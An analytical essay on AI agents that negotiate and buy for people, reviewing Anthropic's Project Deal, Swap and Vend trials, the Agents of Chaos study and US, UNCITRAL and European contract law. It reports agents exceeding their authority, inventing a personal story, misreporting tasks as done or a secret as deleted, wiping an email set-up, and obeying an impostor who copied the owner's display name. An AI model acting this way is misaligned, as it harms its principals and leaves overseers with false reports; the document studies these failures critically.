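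Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. This may well be right, and real customers would find it even harder to notice, because they would see only one set of results instead of four. But the evidence is weaker than the matching fairness scores suggest. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate preference.

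Averaging the fairness ratings may also have concealed complaints. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, unhappy Haiku buyers would lower the average and unhappy Haiku sellers would raise it, leaving it near 4 even if all of them had noticed a disadvantage. Separate averages for buyers and sellers would reveal this.

Some people may have noticed the cost without minding much. At $2.50 a deal, five deals cost about $12.50, and getting a book they really wanted could easily make up for that.

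People also went along with their agent in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If each decision had two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. Going along wasn't necessarily a mistake, because such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer. But these were experts working alongside their agent, and a traveller whose agent books her hotel sees even less of how it decided.

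She could read the whole transcript, but this becomes impractical as agents do more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

A company could lose much more than $12.50. Roggio, writing about online retail, points out that a merchant might not notice that a weaker purchasing agent consistently pays suppliers slightly more. If a company buys $5 million of goods a year and overpays by 2%, it loses $100,000, but each invoice looks normal. To detect this, it would have to give many similar purchases to different models and compare the prices. Even with 782 deals, Anthropic's estimate of what Opus saved a buyer had a margin of error of about $2 either way, judging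 by the reported *p*-value.

### Instructions to bargain hard

In interviews, one volunteer asked for an agent that would negotiate hard and open with very low offers, while another worried about seeming like "a haggler" to coworkers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, which could also be chance. Aggressive instructions didn't significantly change the likelihood of a sale either.

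These results don't rule out an effect from instructions. The *p*-value for buyers was 0.778, which implies a margin of error of nearly $4. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers as much as $3.30 per item or cost them as much as $4.50. That range includes effects as large as the $2.45 advantage from Opus. People also chose their own instructions, so the aggressive group may have differed in other ways.

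Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected their agents' performance. In the MIT competition, the top scorer in the contract settings also had a detailed prompt about how to prepare. Perhaps a line such as "negotiate hard" has little effect compared with a detailed method. Anthropic's agents weren't ignoring their instructions, since Rowan's agent kept its cowboy persona even when selling a plush dog.

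### A second snowboard and an invented house move

When the volunteers met to exchange their goods, one of them received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. His agent had matched his taste well but evidently had no information about what he owned. Better negotiating would only have lowered the price. One more interview question, or a chance to approve the purchase, would probably have prevented the duplicate purchase.

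In another purchase, an agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, saying it wanted them as a gift for itself. Its principal, Mikaela, had told it to buy itself something for under $5, so the agent was within its authority. Someone who read only the chat could easily have mistaken the purchase for disloyalty.

The invented house move came up in a long discussion that began when one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog and a colleague's agent was interested. After a delay, that agent wrote that life had been busy with "moving into my new place" and mentioned a chair that started conversations. Anthropic believes Claude made this up because it was playing a person chatting online instead of acting as someone's agent.

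The agent failed to keep to its role by speaking as if it were the person it represented. This differs from echoing, in which an agent speaks as if it were the other side. The mistake did no harm here, and the two employees and the dog had their day out. In a sale, a made-up personal story could influence what the other side agrees to.

### Project Swap: what a five-minute chat leaves out

Anthropic followed this with a more controlled trial, described in *Project Swap* (September 2026), in which employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. Each participant talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then pitched, haggled and made deals on their behalf to get them a summer book they would enjoy.

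The participants also ranked ten books so the researchers could compare their rankings with their agents'. Ten books make 45 possible pairs, and the agents put 61% of them in the same order as their principals. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, though guessing would get 50%. Kendall's tau, a common measure of how well two rankings match, subtracts the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. If there were no ties, the agents scored 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

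According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. Trading skill can't make up for this, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent chooses between two books and always gets the one it chooses. If it judges 61% of pairs correctly, its principal gets the book she prefers 61% of the time. An agent that knew her taste perfectly but won only 80% of its trades would get her the right book 80% of the time.

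The researchers then reran every office's market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal, because the researchers varied the instructions instead of relying on what people had asked for. The result still depends on which models and instructions they tried, since a small change of wording would matter less than a switch to a much weaker model. The reruns were also simulations, so nobody actually exchanged books.

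The participants in both trials worked for Anthropic, which makes the model. They traded with colleagues, over small sums or a single book, and nobody set out to cheat them. The price differences between models are still fairly convincing, because Anthropic assigned the models at random. The participants' satisfaction and willingness to pay are weaker evidence of what the public would think.

### Shop agents that talked all night

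An agent that runs a business may have no natural point to stop talking. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of a trial with the company Andon Labs, in which an agent called Claudius sold snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. The two agents discussed strategy in their own Slack channel.

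Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had chatted all night and moved on to "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, with revenue of $527 plus an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius replied with an "ultimate final confirmation". Anthropic compares this to Claude Opus 4's "spiritual bliss" conversations.

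The night-time chats that Anthropic reports between two agents are the clearest case of a long conversation causing drift in a working business. Both agents used the same underlying model, and they kept congratulating each other long after they had run out of things to discuss. More forceful prompting eventually stopped this. But Anthropic gives only one excerpt, doesn't say on how many nights this happened, and doesn't link the chats to any bad purchase or price.

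The shop's more expensive failures happened in ordinary dealings with customers. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the shop gave up money in other ways, because Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It shared many of Claudius's weaknesses, and Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money in spite of Cash.

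Set procedures worked better. Before quoting a price or delivery date for a new product, Claudius had to check both with its research tools. The prices and delivery times it quoted increased but became more realistic. Claudius also could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

### The onion contract and other promises

Neither safeguard prevented the agents from making promises. A product engineer asked Claudius about buying a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash supported the idea and wrote up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and he and the shop would then settle any difference between what he paid and the agreed price.

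If onions cost $0.80 a pound in January, the shop would owe the engineer 400 × $0.15 = $60. If they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. The engineer had asked to buy onions, but Cash's plan was only a bet on their price. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958 that bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan.

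In this case, a person or program needed to check the terms before the agents agreed to them. The meaning of a request changed within a few messages, so a long conversation was not the cause, and knowing the engineer better wouldn't have helped.

Claudius also exceeded its authority when, after an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When someone pointed out that it wasn't authorized to hire anyone, Claudius replied that the CEO would have to approve it anyway. In a vote on a name for the CEO agent, an employee persuaded Claudius that a whole department had supported his choice. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member named Mihir was the actual CEO, and Anthropic had to step in.

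Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters run their own tests. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The reporters were trying to make the shop fail, so ordinary customers would probably do less damage.

Project Vend helps reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to simulate. It is much harder to tell from it what fixed them, because Anthropic kept changing the model, tools and prompts while the shop was running. The staff had also begun to tire of pushing for discounts, which would have improved profits whatever the agents did.

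### Message loops that ended by themselves

Early reports of agents trapped in endless conversations can be badly wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, storage, control of their own servers and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers talked to them, and many tried to make them fail.

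A person was prompting two of the agents every few messages, but the agents seemed to be stuck replying to each other, and their alarmed owner shut one down. The researchers then tried to create a loop on purpose by telling two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's posts with a comment and a follow-up question. The agents talked for about an hour, designed a system for coordinating their work, and then switched off the scheduled tasks that kept the exchange going.

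Shapira and colleagues first reported that this conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The later version of their paper, which links its claims to the original logs, gives the length as one hour, so the first version overstated it by a factor of more than 200. Both mistakes made the agents look more prone to looping than they were.

In another test, Flux mistook its own posts, which appeared in the channel with its user ID, for messages from a second copy of itself. It began publishing its source code so that the two "copies" could compare, then worked out the mistake after about six minutes. Luo and Laban's experiments with mislabelled transcripts produced similar confusion about who had said what.

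Some of the more persistent loops didn't involve a conversation. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, it started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the job was done. Another agent, told to check its email and reply when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly until it was limited to unread mail.

### Whose orders an agent follows

Shapira and colleagues call the person who sets up an agent and controls its permissions its owner, and everyone else a non-owner. The agents carried out most non-owner requests that didn't look obviously harmful. When a researcher told the agent Ash that he urgently needed some emails, it sent him a list of 124, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number (planted for the test) but forwarded the whole email that contained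 it.

Asking for confirmation doesn't help if the agent asks the wrong person. A researcher who was not Ash's owner told it a secret by email and then wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it suggested resetting its entire email set-up. It asked her twice to confirm before wiping the set-up, which the owner then had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but it was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

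The *Agents of Chaos* website (Shapira, 2026) describes authority among these agents as "conversationally constructed", meaning that someone with enough confidence, context or persistence can change whom an agent treats as in charge. In one case, Ash refused a researcher's demands more than 12 times, then gave in after the researcher kept reminding it of a real privacy mistake it had made. In another, a researcher changed his display name to match the owner's and wrote to Ash in a new channel, where it had no previous messages to compare. Ash accepted him as the owner, rewrote its own instruction files and gave him administrator access.

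The impostor succeeded because the conversation was new, although a new conversation might have protected Ash from the pressure in the first channel. Checking the sender's account instead of the displayed name would have stopped the impostor in any channel.

The agents also resisted many attacks. Ash rejected every kind of prompt injection tried on it, at least 14 in all. Talking to another agent can also make an agent more careful. Doug, one of the Claude agents, noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to another agent, Mira. Doug warned Mira, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy without being told to.

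Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures were possible, not to estimate how often they occur. They also went against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, which isn't meant for several users at once. People initiated most of the actions, so the study is better evidence about whom agents obey than about how they drift when they interact only with each other.

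### Thin knowledge or a long conversation

To separate these failures, it helps to ask whether the agent could have made the same mistake in its first message and whether knowing more about its principal would have prevented it.

| Failure | Main cause | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A second snowboard | Thin knowledge | Ask what the principal already owns |
| Books ranked in the wrong order | Thin knowledge | A longer interview |
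| "Eternal transcendence" | Long conversation | A time to stop |
| Ash's surrender after 12 refusals | Long conversation | Refer repeated demands to the owner |
| The onion contract | No check on the terms | Review before agreeing |
| The impostor owner | No check on identity | Verify the account |
| Haiku's worse prices | A weaker model | A stronger model |

The invented house move is harder to classify. The agent had little information about its principal's life, and the discussion went on long enough that the agent needed more material. A fuller interview or a quicker agreement might have prevented the invention.

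Reminding the snowboard buyer's agent of its instructions every few turns would not have helped, because the missing fact was never in them. A longer interview would not have stopped Claudius and Cash from talking for too long. A trial could test thin knowledge and long conversation together by giving some agents a five-minute interview and others a thirty-minute one, then stopping half of each group's conversations early. The longer interview should reduce mistakes caused by thin knowledge, and stopping early should reduce those caused by long conversation. Project Swap comes closest to this trial, but it tested models and instructions, not the length of the conversation.

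### Agents that negotiate for companies and groups

Outside office trials, agents already make binding deals with suppliers for Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), but how much authority such agents should have is still unsettled.

A company might let its agent sign any contract under $50,000 and send larger ones to a manager. This would limit the loss from a single mistake, but not from a small mistake repeated across many contracts. If the agent overpaid by $500 on each of 1,000 contracts under the limit, the company would lose $500,000 without the manager reviewing any of them.

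Reports like this are good evidence that large companies trust agents with real contracts, but they don't reliably show how well the agents perform. Companies and software vendors choose which results to publish, and the size of a saving depends on which price they compare against. Suppose a supplier quotes $100, the agent negotiates the price down to $95, and a human buyer would have got $94. The company can report a 5% saving even though it paid a dollar more than it would have with the human buyer. The supplier may also have a person negotiating for it, in which case we learn little from the deal about how two agents interact.

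Ordinary users' agents are starting to interact as well. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) cite a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add food to a shared order, and OpenAI's dots, which give each team member an agent in a shared space. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in similar situations with simulated users. In all four settings, groups did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

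Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted. These agents also knew too little, since each represents one person and has to guess what the others want. The researchers fixed more of the failed group orders when they blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages than when they just had the agents try again.

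## The law: when an agent's words bind the person behind it

If an AI agent accepts a price that its principal had ruled out, she may still have to pay it. Lawyers can analyse the problem under agency law, which developed for human representatives, or under the newer rules on automated contracts. Her spending limit matters much more under agency law, where the result depends on what she authorised, than under the newer rules, which treat the software as her tool and its acts as her own.

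### Why software is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. A company can be an agent because the law treats it as a person, but a program can't because it has no legal capacity to consent, owe duties or pay damages. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* quotes the standard American description of programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

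People can make contracts through a tool. If a shop's computer accepts an order overnight, the shop has sold the goods, even if nobody there was awake.

Unlike the AI agent itself, the company that supplies it can be a legal agent. Wu argues that only the provider behind the code can hold delegated authority or exceed it. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, also consider providers that act as their customers' legal agents, and warn that this role brings many duties. The same purchase can therefore be described as the buyer using a tool or as the buyer appointing a company that used a tool for her, and her spending limit matters more in the second case.

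### A $600 ceiling and a $680 deal

Suppose a buyer tells her agent to buy a refurbished laptop for at most $600. After 30 turns with the seller's agent, her agent accepts a price of $680. The seller, who doesn't know about the limit, ships the laptop.

If the buyer had sent a human assistant, a court would start with actual authority. This covers what she told the assistant to do and whatever is necessary or incidental to it, as the assistant reasonably understands her wishes. If she had said "around $600", a reasonable assistant might have paid $610, but an instruction to pay "at most $600" does not authorize paying $680.

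Apparent authority could still bind her. Suppose she had written to the seller, "My assistant will settle the price with you." The seller could reasonably believe the assistant was free to agree to an ordinary price, and a limit she never mentioned to the seller wouldn't protect her. As in the hotel booking, the assistant's own claim to have a $700 budget wouldn't create apparent authority.

It's harder to say what the user of an AI agent has told the seller. She may have only connected her account and payment card to a marketplace. The seller could argue that by doing so she presented the agent as free to buy at ordinary prices. She could reply that the card is only a way to pay and doesn't show how much she has agreed to pay. A signed mandate stating her limit would remove much of this doubt.

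If the assistant had neither kind of authority, the buyer could still ratify the deal, which means adopting it afterwards. Keeping and using the laptop after learning the price would probably be enough. She would have to accept the whole deal, so she couldn't keep the laptop and pay only $600. She would also have to know the important facts, and a confirmation email she never opened is weak evidence that she did. Stern and Greenwood suggest that a customer who has a chance to correct an error and lets it pass has arguably ratified the purchase. But if the agent that overspent also reads her email and replies "All good!", she has not approved anything herself.

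If the agent lacked authority and the buyer does not ratify the contract, the buyer owes nothing under it. The seller could instead sue the human assistant for wrongly claiming to have authority. An AI agent has no money, so this claim is worth something only if the provider counts as the legal agent.

### Contracts that no human has read

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)*, or UETA, is a template for state laws that covers automated contracts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 states have adopted it. New York is the exception, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes, but the federal E-SIGN Act applies there too. Under E-SIGN, a court can't reject a contract just because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable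 to the person being bound.

UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. The official comments give the example of a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer. According to the comments, the intention needed to form a contract comes from how people program and use the machines.

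The laptop buyer therefore can't escape the deal by proving that she never saw it. The seller's use of an agent doesn't help her either, since section 14 expressly covers deals where both sides use one.

Her better argument is that she had forbidden this purchase. Section 14 doesn't settle that. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was her act, and under the comments, her electronic agent's acts count as hers. But their example is a computer that orders goods "within particular parameters", and $680 was outside the parameters she had set. The drafters assumed that a program could do only what its programming allowed. But they foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

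A court would probably still hold her to the contract. UETA's comments start from the general rule that people are responsible for the results of the tools they use, and the seller had no way to see her limit. She would then be worse off than if she had sent a human assistant and given the seller no reason to think he had authority to make the deal. A court could avoid that difference by applying the authority rules to software by analogy, or by treating the provider as her legal agent. UETA's text doesn't clearly require or prevent either step.

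Section 14 also leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, which matters when words have drifted in meaning. Courts generally ask what a reasonable person would have understood. In the hotel example, a court would probably apply the hotel's meaning of "flex", because the traveller's agent accepted the rate after receiving an explanation of it. The answer would be less clear if two agents had developed a private meaning for a word, because contract law respects a meaning that both parties share, and here only their software would share it.

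### Undoing a mistake

UETA's rules for correcting errors, in section 10, help the laptop buyer less than one might expect. They cover three situations.

One is a failure to follow an agreed security procedure. Suppose the marketplace's rules require buyers to register a price limit and sellers' programs to check every order against it. If the buyer registered her $600 limit but the seller's program skipped the check, she could cancel, because she followed the procedure and the seller would have caught the error by following it too. This rule wouldn't help her if she had never registered a limit.

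Another is a mistake a person makes when dealing with someone else's machine. Suppose the buyer haggles with the seller's agent herself and types "$860" when she means $680, and the agent accepts without asking her to confirm. She can cancel if she promptly reports the mistake, follows reasonable instructions for returning the laptop, and has not benefited from the laptop. The seller can't remove this right in its terms of sale.

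She loses this right when she sends an agent in her place, because Section 10(2) applies only to "an error made by the individual", and the official comments classify a machine's mistake as a system error. A buyer may therefore have an automatic right to cancel the deal if she mistypes a price, but not if her agent ignores her instructions.

Some commentators read the section more generously. Stern and Greenwood describe it as allowing customers to reverse their shopping agent's mistakes if the agent gave them no chance to correct an error. The Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view and adds that the right applies "even if the user made the error". But the section's wording limits the right to errors the user made. The generous reading works better if the shopping agent counts as the provider's machine and the customer made an error while instructing it, such as typing a limit of $6,000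 instead of $600. Even then, the contract she wants to cancel is with the seller, not the provider.

Everything else falls under the general law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood set out the American test for a mistake by one party. The buyer must show that

- the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract,
- it had a material effect that harmed her,
- she did not bear the risk of it, and
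- the seller knew or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the deal would be unconscionable.

She could argue that her basic assumption was that the agent would obey its limit. Whether an extra $80 is material is debatable. A bigger problem is that a court might decide that anyone who lets a language model spend money accepts the risk that it will overspend. She would also have to show that the seller had reason to know of the mistake, because $680 for a laptop is far from unconscionable.

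Large, strange errors are therefore easier to undo than small, ordinary ones. In Stern and Greenwood's example, a shopping agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. A seller might well suspect that a household doesn't need 100 mugs, but $680 looks like a normal price for a laptop. Most of the overspending in the negotiation experiments looked similarly ordinary.

### The UNCITRAL model law

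In July 2024, the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer template for national laws, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can respond differently to the same input, as language models often do.

Under Article 5, as under section 14 of UETA, a contract doesn't fail merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to identify the person behind an automated action. Otherwise, the action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose. The guide lists factors for deciding who that is, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The laptop buyer set the ceiling and would have received the laptop, so the acceptance is hers, and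 an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change that.

But attributing an action to someone does not by itself make her liable for it. The guide leaves the consequences to other law, such as the rules on mistake, and according to the guide, Article 7 does not displace agency law. Like UETA, the model law therefore leaves open whether to treat an AI agent as a tool or to apply the legal rules on authority.

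Countries can add Article 8, an optional rule on unexpected actions. Under it, the seller can't rely on the agent's acceptance if both of these conditions hold:

1. the buyer could not reasonably have expected the action, and
2. the seller knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it.

If both hold, she can deny that there is a contract at $680. She doesn't get the laptop for $600 instead.

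Under the first condition, a buyer with a less reliable AI agent might, oddly, have less protection, because the agent's overspending is easier to foresee. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they broke their buyers' budgets. A provider's warning that its agent "may exceed your limits" could weaken the buyer's position further. The guide softens this a little by noting that users may not readily understand information about how a system works.

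Sellers need the second condition to be sure of a sale to an agent, but it makes the buyer bear the loss whenever her agent's mistake looks like an ordinary purchase. This matches what the guide calls the starting point, that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces.

### The European rules for consumers' assistants

The model rules from the European Law Institute, a non-profit body that drafts proposals for legal reform, shift more of the risk away from consumers. The institute's members adopted the rules on 15 April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). Like UNCITRAL's, they are proposals rather than law.

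The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that the rules separate a consumer's contract with the company that supplies her digital assistant from her contract with the business she buys from through it. Under Article 6, the supplier must have the assistant ask her to confirm a purchase or give her a chance to object, or else let her opt out entirely. In the laptop case, a confirmation request would have shown her the $680 before she owed anything.

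Article 22 limits when the assistant's actions count as the consumer's. If the assistant departs from reasonable expectations by malfunctioning or overreaching, she may not be responsible for what it does. Exceeding a clear $600 limit seems likely to qualify. According to the Institute, this safeguard depends on how the assistant behaved and does not also require that the seller knew about the problem.

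| Rule | The seller had no reason to know of the $600 limit | The seller knew the agent was breaking its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law, with a human agent | She pays only if she made the agent appear authorised, or ratifies | She pays only if she ratifies |
| UETA with the law of mistake | She probably pays | She may be able to cancel |
| UNCITRAL with Article 8 | She pays, unless other law excuses her | She can refuse if the overspending wasn't reasonably foreseeable |
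| European Law Institute | She may not have to pay | She may not have to pay |

At the Institute's webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether this is fair to traders who deal with an unpredictable assistant. She also doubted that treating assistants as tools avoids agency law, because several of the rules closely resemble it. I would count limits on attribution among those rules, since they do roughly what limits on authority do for a human agent.

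The rules are for consumers, so a company's purchasing agent would fall outside them. The European Law Institute is now working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms for both consumer and business deals. That project runs until March 2027, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

### What a seller's software knows

Under several of these rules, the outcome depends on what the seller knew, which is hard to establish when the seller is also represented by software. Suppose the buyer's agent wrote "My limit is $600" at turn 4, and the seller's agent received the message but nobody at the company read it.

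If the seller had used a human salesperson, the law would normally treat the company as knowing what that person learned on the job. A program isn't a legal agent, so that rule doesn't automatically apply. UNCITRAL considered a rule under which a person's intentions or knowledge might be inferred from how they designed and deployed a system, but left the question to judges.

Singapore's Court of Appeal gave one answer in Quoine v B2C2 in 2020. B2C2 traded by computer on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's programmer had set an emergency price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case market data ran out. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut off the data, and the exchange's software forced some customers to buy ether at B2C2's emergency price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

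Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 knew the buyers had made a mistake. The programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and no human knew of the trades as they happened. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he expected that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. It found that he had no such expectation and had set the price as a precaution, and the contracts stood. It also found that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have allowed the court to undo trades that any reasonable trader would at once have recognised as a fundamental error.

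The majority's approach is hard to apply to a language model. The person who set up the laptop seller's agent did not choose its reply at turn 30 and probably never thought about this buyer. If only that person's knowledge counted, sellers would nearly always be innocent, unless, for instance, the system prompt contained the line "if a buyer's agent reveals its limit, push past it." Mance's approach suits language models better because a court could ask what a reasonable person reading the transcript would have realised. The phrase "should have known" in UNCITRAL's Article 8 allows a similar question.

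Even a full transcript may not show that the seller had reason to suspect a mistake when the agent offered $680, because buyers often say "My limit is $600" as a bluff and then pay more. "My principal has capped me at $600 and I can't approve more" is stronger evidence, especially if the agent goes over the cap without reporting any new instructions. The 30 turns matter mainly as evidence, since a long conversation gives the seller's side more chances to see the limit. The number of turns doesn't by itself make an agreement invalid.

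### A chatbot's wrong answer

A company can also be liable for what its software writes even when no contract is made. In Moffatt v Air Canada, decided in February 2024 by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, a man asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. A linked page on the same website gave the actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

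Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the customer had reasonably relied on it. He won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

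The case is good evidence that blaming the chatbot is a poor defence, but it is a narrow precedent. Other courts don't have to follow the tribunal, and the customer won under the law of negligence, not contract. The customer was also a person rather than an AI agent. If the laptop seller's agent had wrongly promised a 30-day return period, the buyer's agent could have checked the returns page in a second, so a court might decide that relying on the chat alone was less reasonable. But the seller's agent could have checked the page just as easily.

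### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most prominent American ruling so far on a shopping agent is about access to a website, not contracts. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's own account. It sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, and in November 2025 it sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop.

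The Ninth Circuit vacated that order on 4 August 2026. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the court that the user accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Perplexity's own servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The court considered the assistant, "however advanced", a tool and not a person under the statute, so it found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim. The ruling did not end the lawsuit, and Amazon can still restrict its users through its terms of service.

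The ruling is too narrow to support a seller's argument that the laptop buyer, as the user who accesses the website, must also be the one who buys. Smith limited the holding to the meaning of "access" on the facts of that case and expressly left other kinds of liability open. The court also interpreted any ambiguity against liability because the anti-hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, and that rule doesn't apply to a dispute over $80.

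The ruling may not cover all shopping agents. Wu points out that it relied on the assistant working through a browser on the user's computer, while other agents run on their provider's machines. Smith left open whether a provider with more control over an agent could itself be the one gaining access.

None of these three decisions involved a contract that two language models had negotiated. Quoine comes closest, but the programs in that case matched orders by fixed rules and did not converse. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit still found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. The results for the $680 laptop are therefore predictions from general rules.

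### Who should bear the loss

When an agent overspends, the loss could fall on the user, the seller, the company that deploys the agent as a product, or the developer of the underlying model. The rules above mostly divide it between the user and the seller.

The case for holding the user to her agent's deal is that she chose to send an agent, she benefits if it does well, and only she could have told it her limit. Sellers also need to know that a sale is final. The case against is that she can't see how well her agent works. Even the volunteers in Project Deal seemed not to notice when they had a weaker model.

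The deployer is usually in a better position to prevent the loss. Suppose its agents make 100,000 purchases a year, and 1% of them exceed the user's limit by an average of $80. Users lose $80,000 in total, but the expected loss per purchase is only 80 cents, too little to be worth a user's time to prevent. The deployer could add a program that checks every price against the user's limit, perhaps for a few thousand dollars, and it would have a strong reason to add one if it had to pay for the overspending. Participants in the European Law Institute's webinar discussed suppliers as the "best risk avoiders" for this kind of reason, and also discussed insurance.

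The main objection, raised by Tang, is that some of the Institute's liability rules might be too heavy for suppliers and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official who praised the project overall, made a similar point. I find this less persuasive for a price ceiling, which a simple program can enforce, than for vague instructions such as "find me something nice", where no supplier can guarantee that the customer will like what its agent picks.

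Contracts often shift the loss to someone else. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that providers use disclaimers to make users responsible for purchases, although a court might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that shifted all responsibility to the user. Stern and Greenwood found that many model developers shift liability to the deployer, sometimes with no cap. A deployer may therefore have to pay the developer's losses while trying to pass its own on to its customers.

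The developer seems a poor choice of party to hold responsible for an ordinary overspend. It doesn't know the buyer's limit, and the deployer decides whether to check prices before paying. Holding the developer responsible would be easier to justify if it had advertised the model as reliable at following budgets or had hidden known failures.

Placing the loss on the seller makes most sense when the seller could have prevented the mistake and the buyer objects early. If the buyer objects before the laptop ships, the seller loses a sale the buyer never wanted. If the buyer objects a week later, the seller also loses the postage and has to resell an opened laptop. A rule that lets buyers cancel only soon after the purchase would keep the seller's losses small and give deployers a reason to notify users as soon as an agent buys something.

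### Loyalty to the buyer

An agent that overspends may just be incompetent, but loyalty becomes an issue when the agent, or the company behind it, serves someone else's interests. A human agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job, and usually has to give up any secret commission.

Suppose one shop offers the laptop for $590, and another offers the same model for $680 and pays the provider a 5% commission. If the provider sends the buyer to the second shop, it earns $34 and she pays $90 more. If the provider is her legal agent and she didn't agree to this, it has breached its duty. If it only supplied a tool, she would have to rely on her contract with the provider or on general consumer law. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that charging merchants for a place in the agent's results, or favouring the provider's own goods, may violate competition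 and consumer-protection law. Articles 12 and 15 of the European Law Institute's rules address conflicts of interest and require suppliers who learn of problematic trading partners to warn users.

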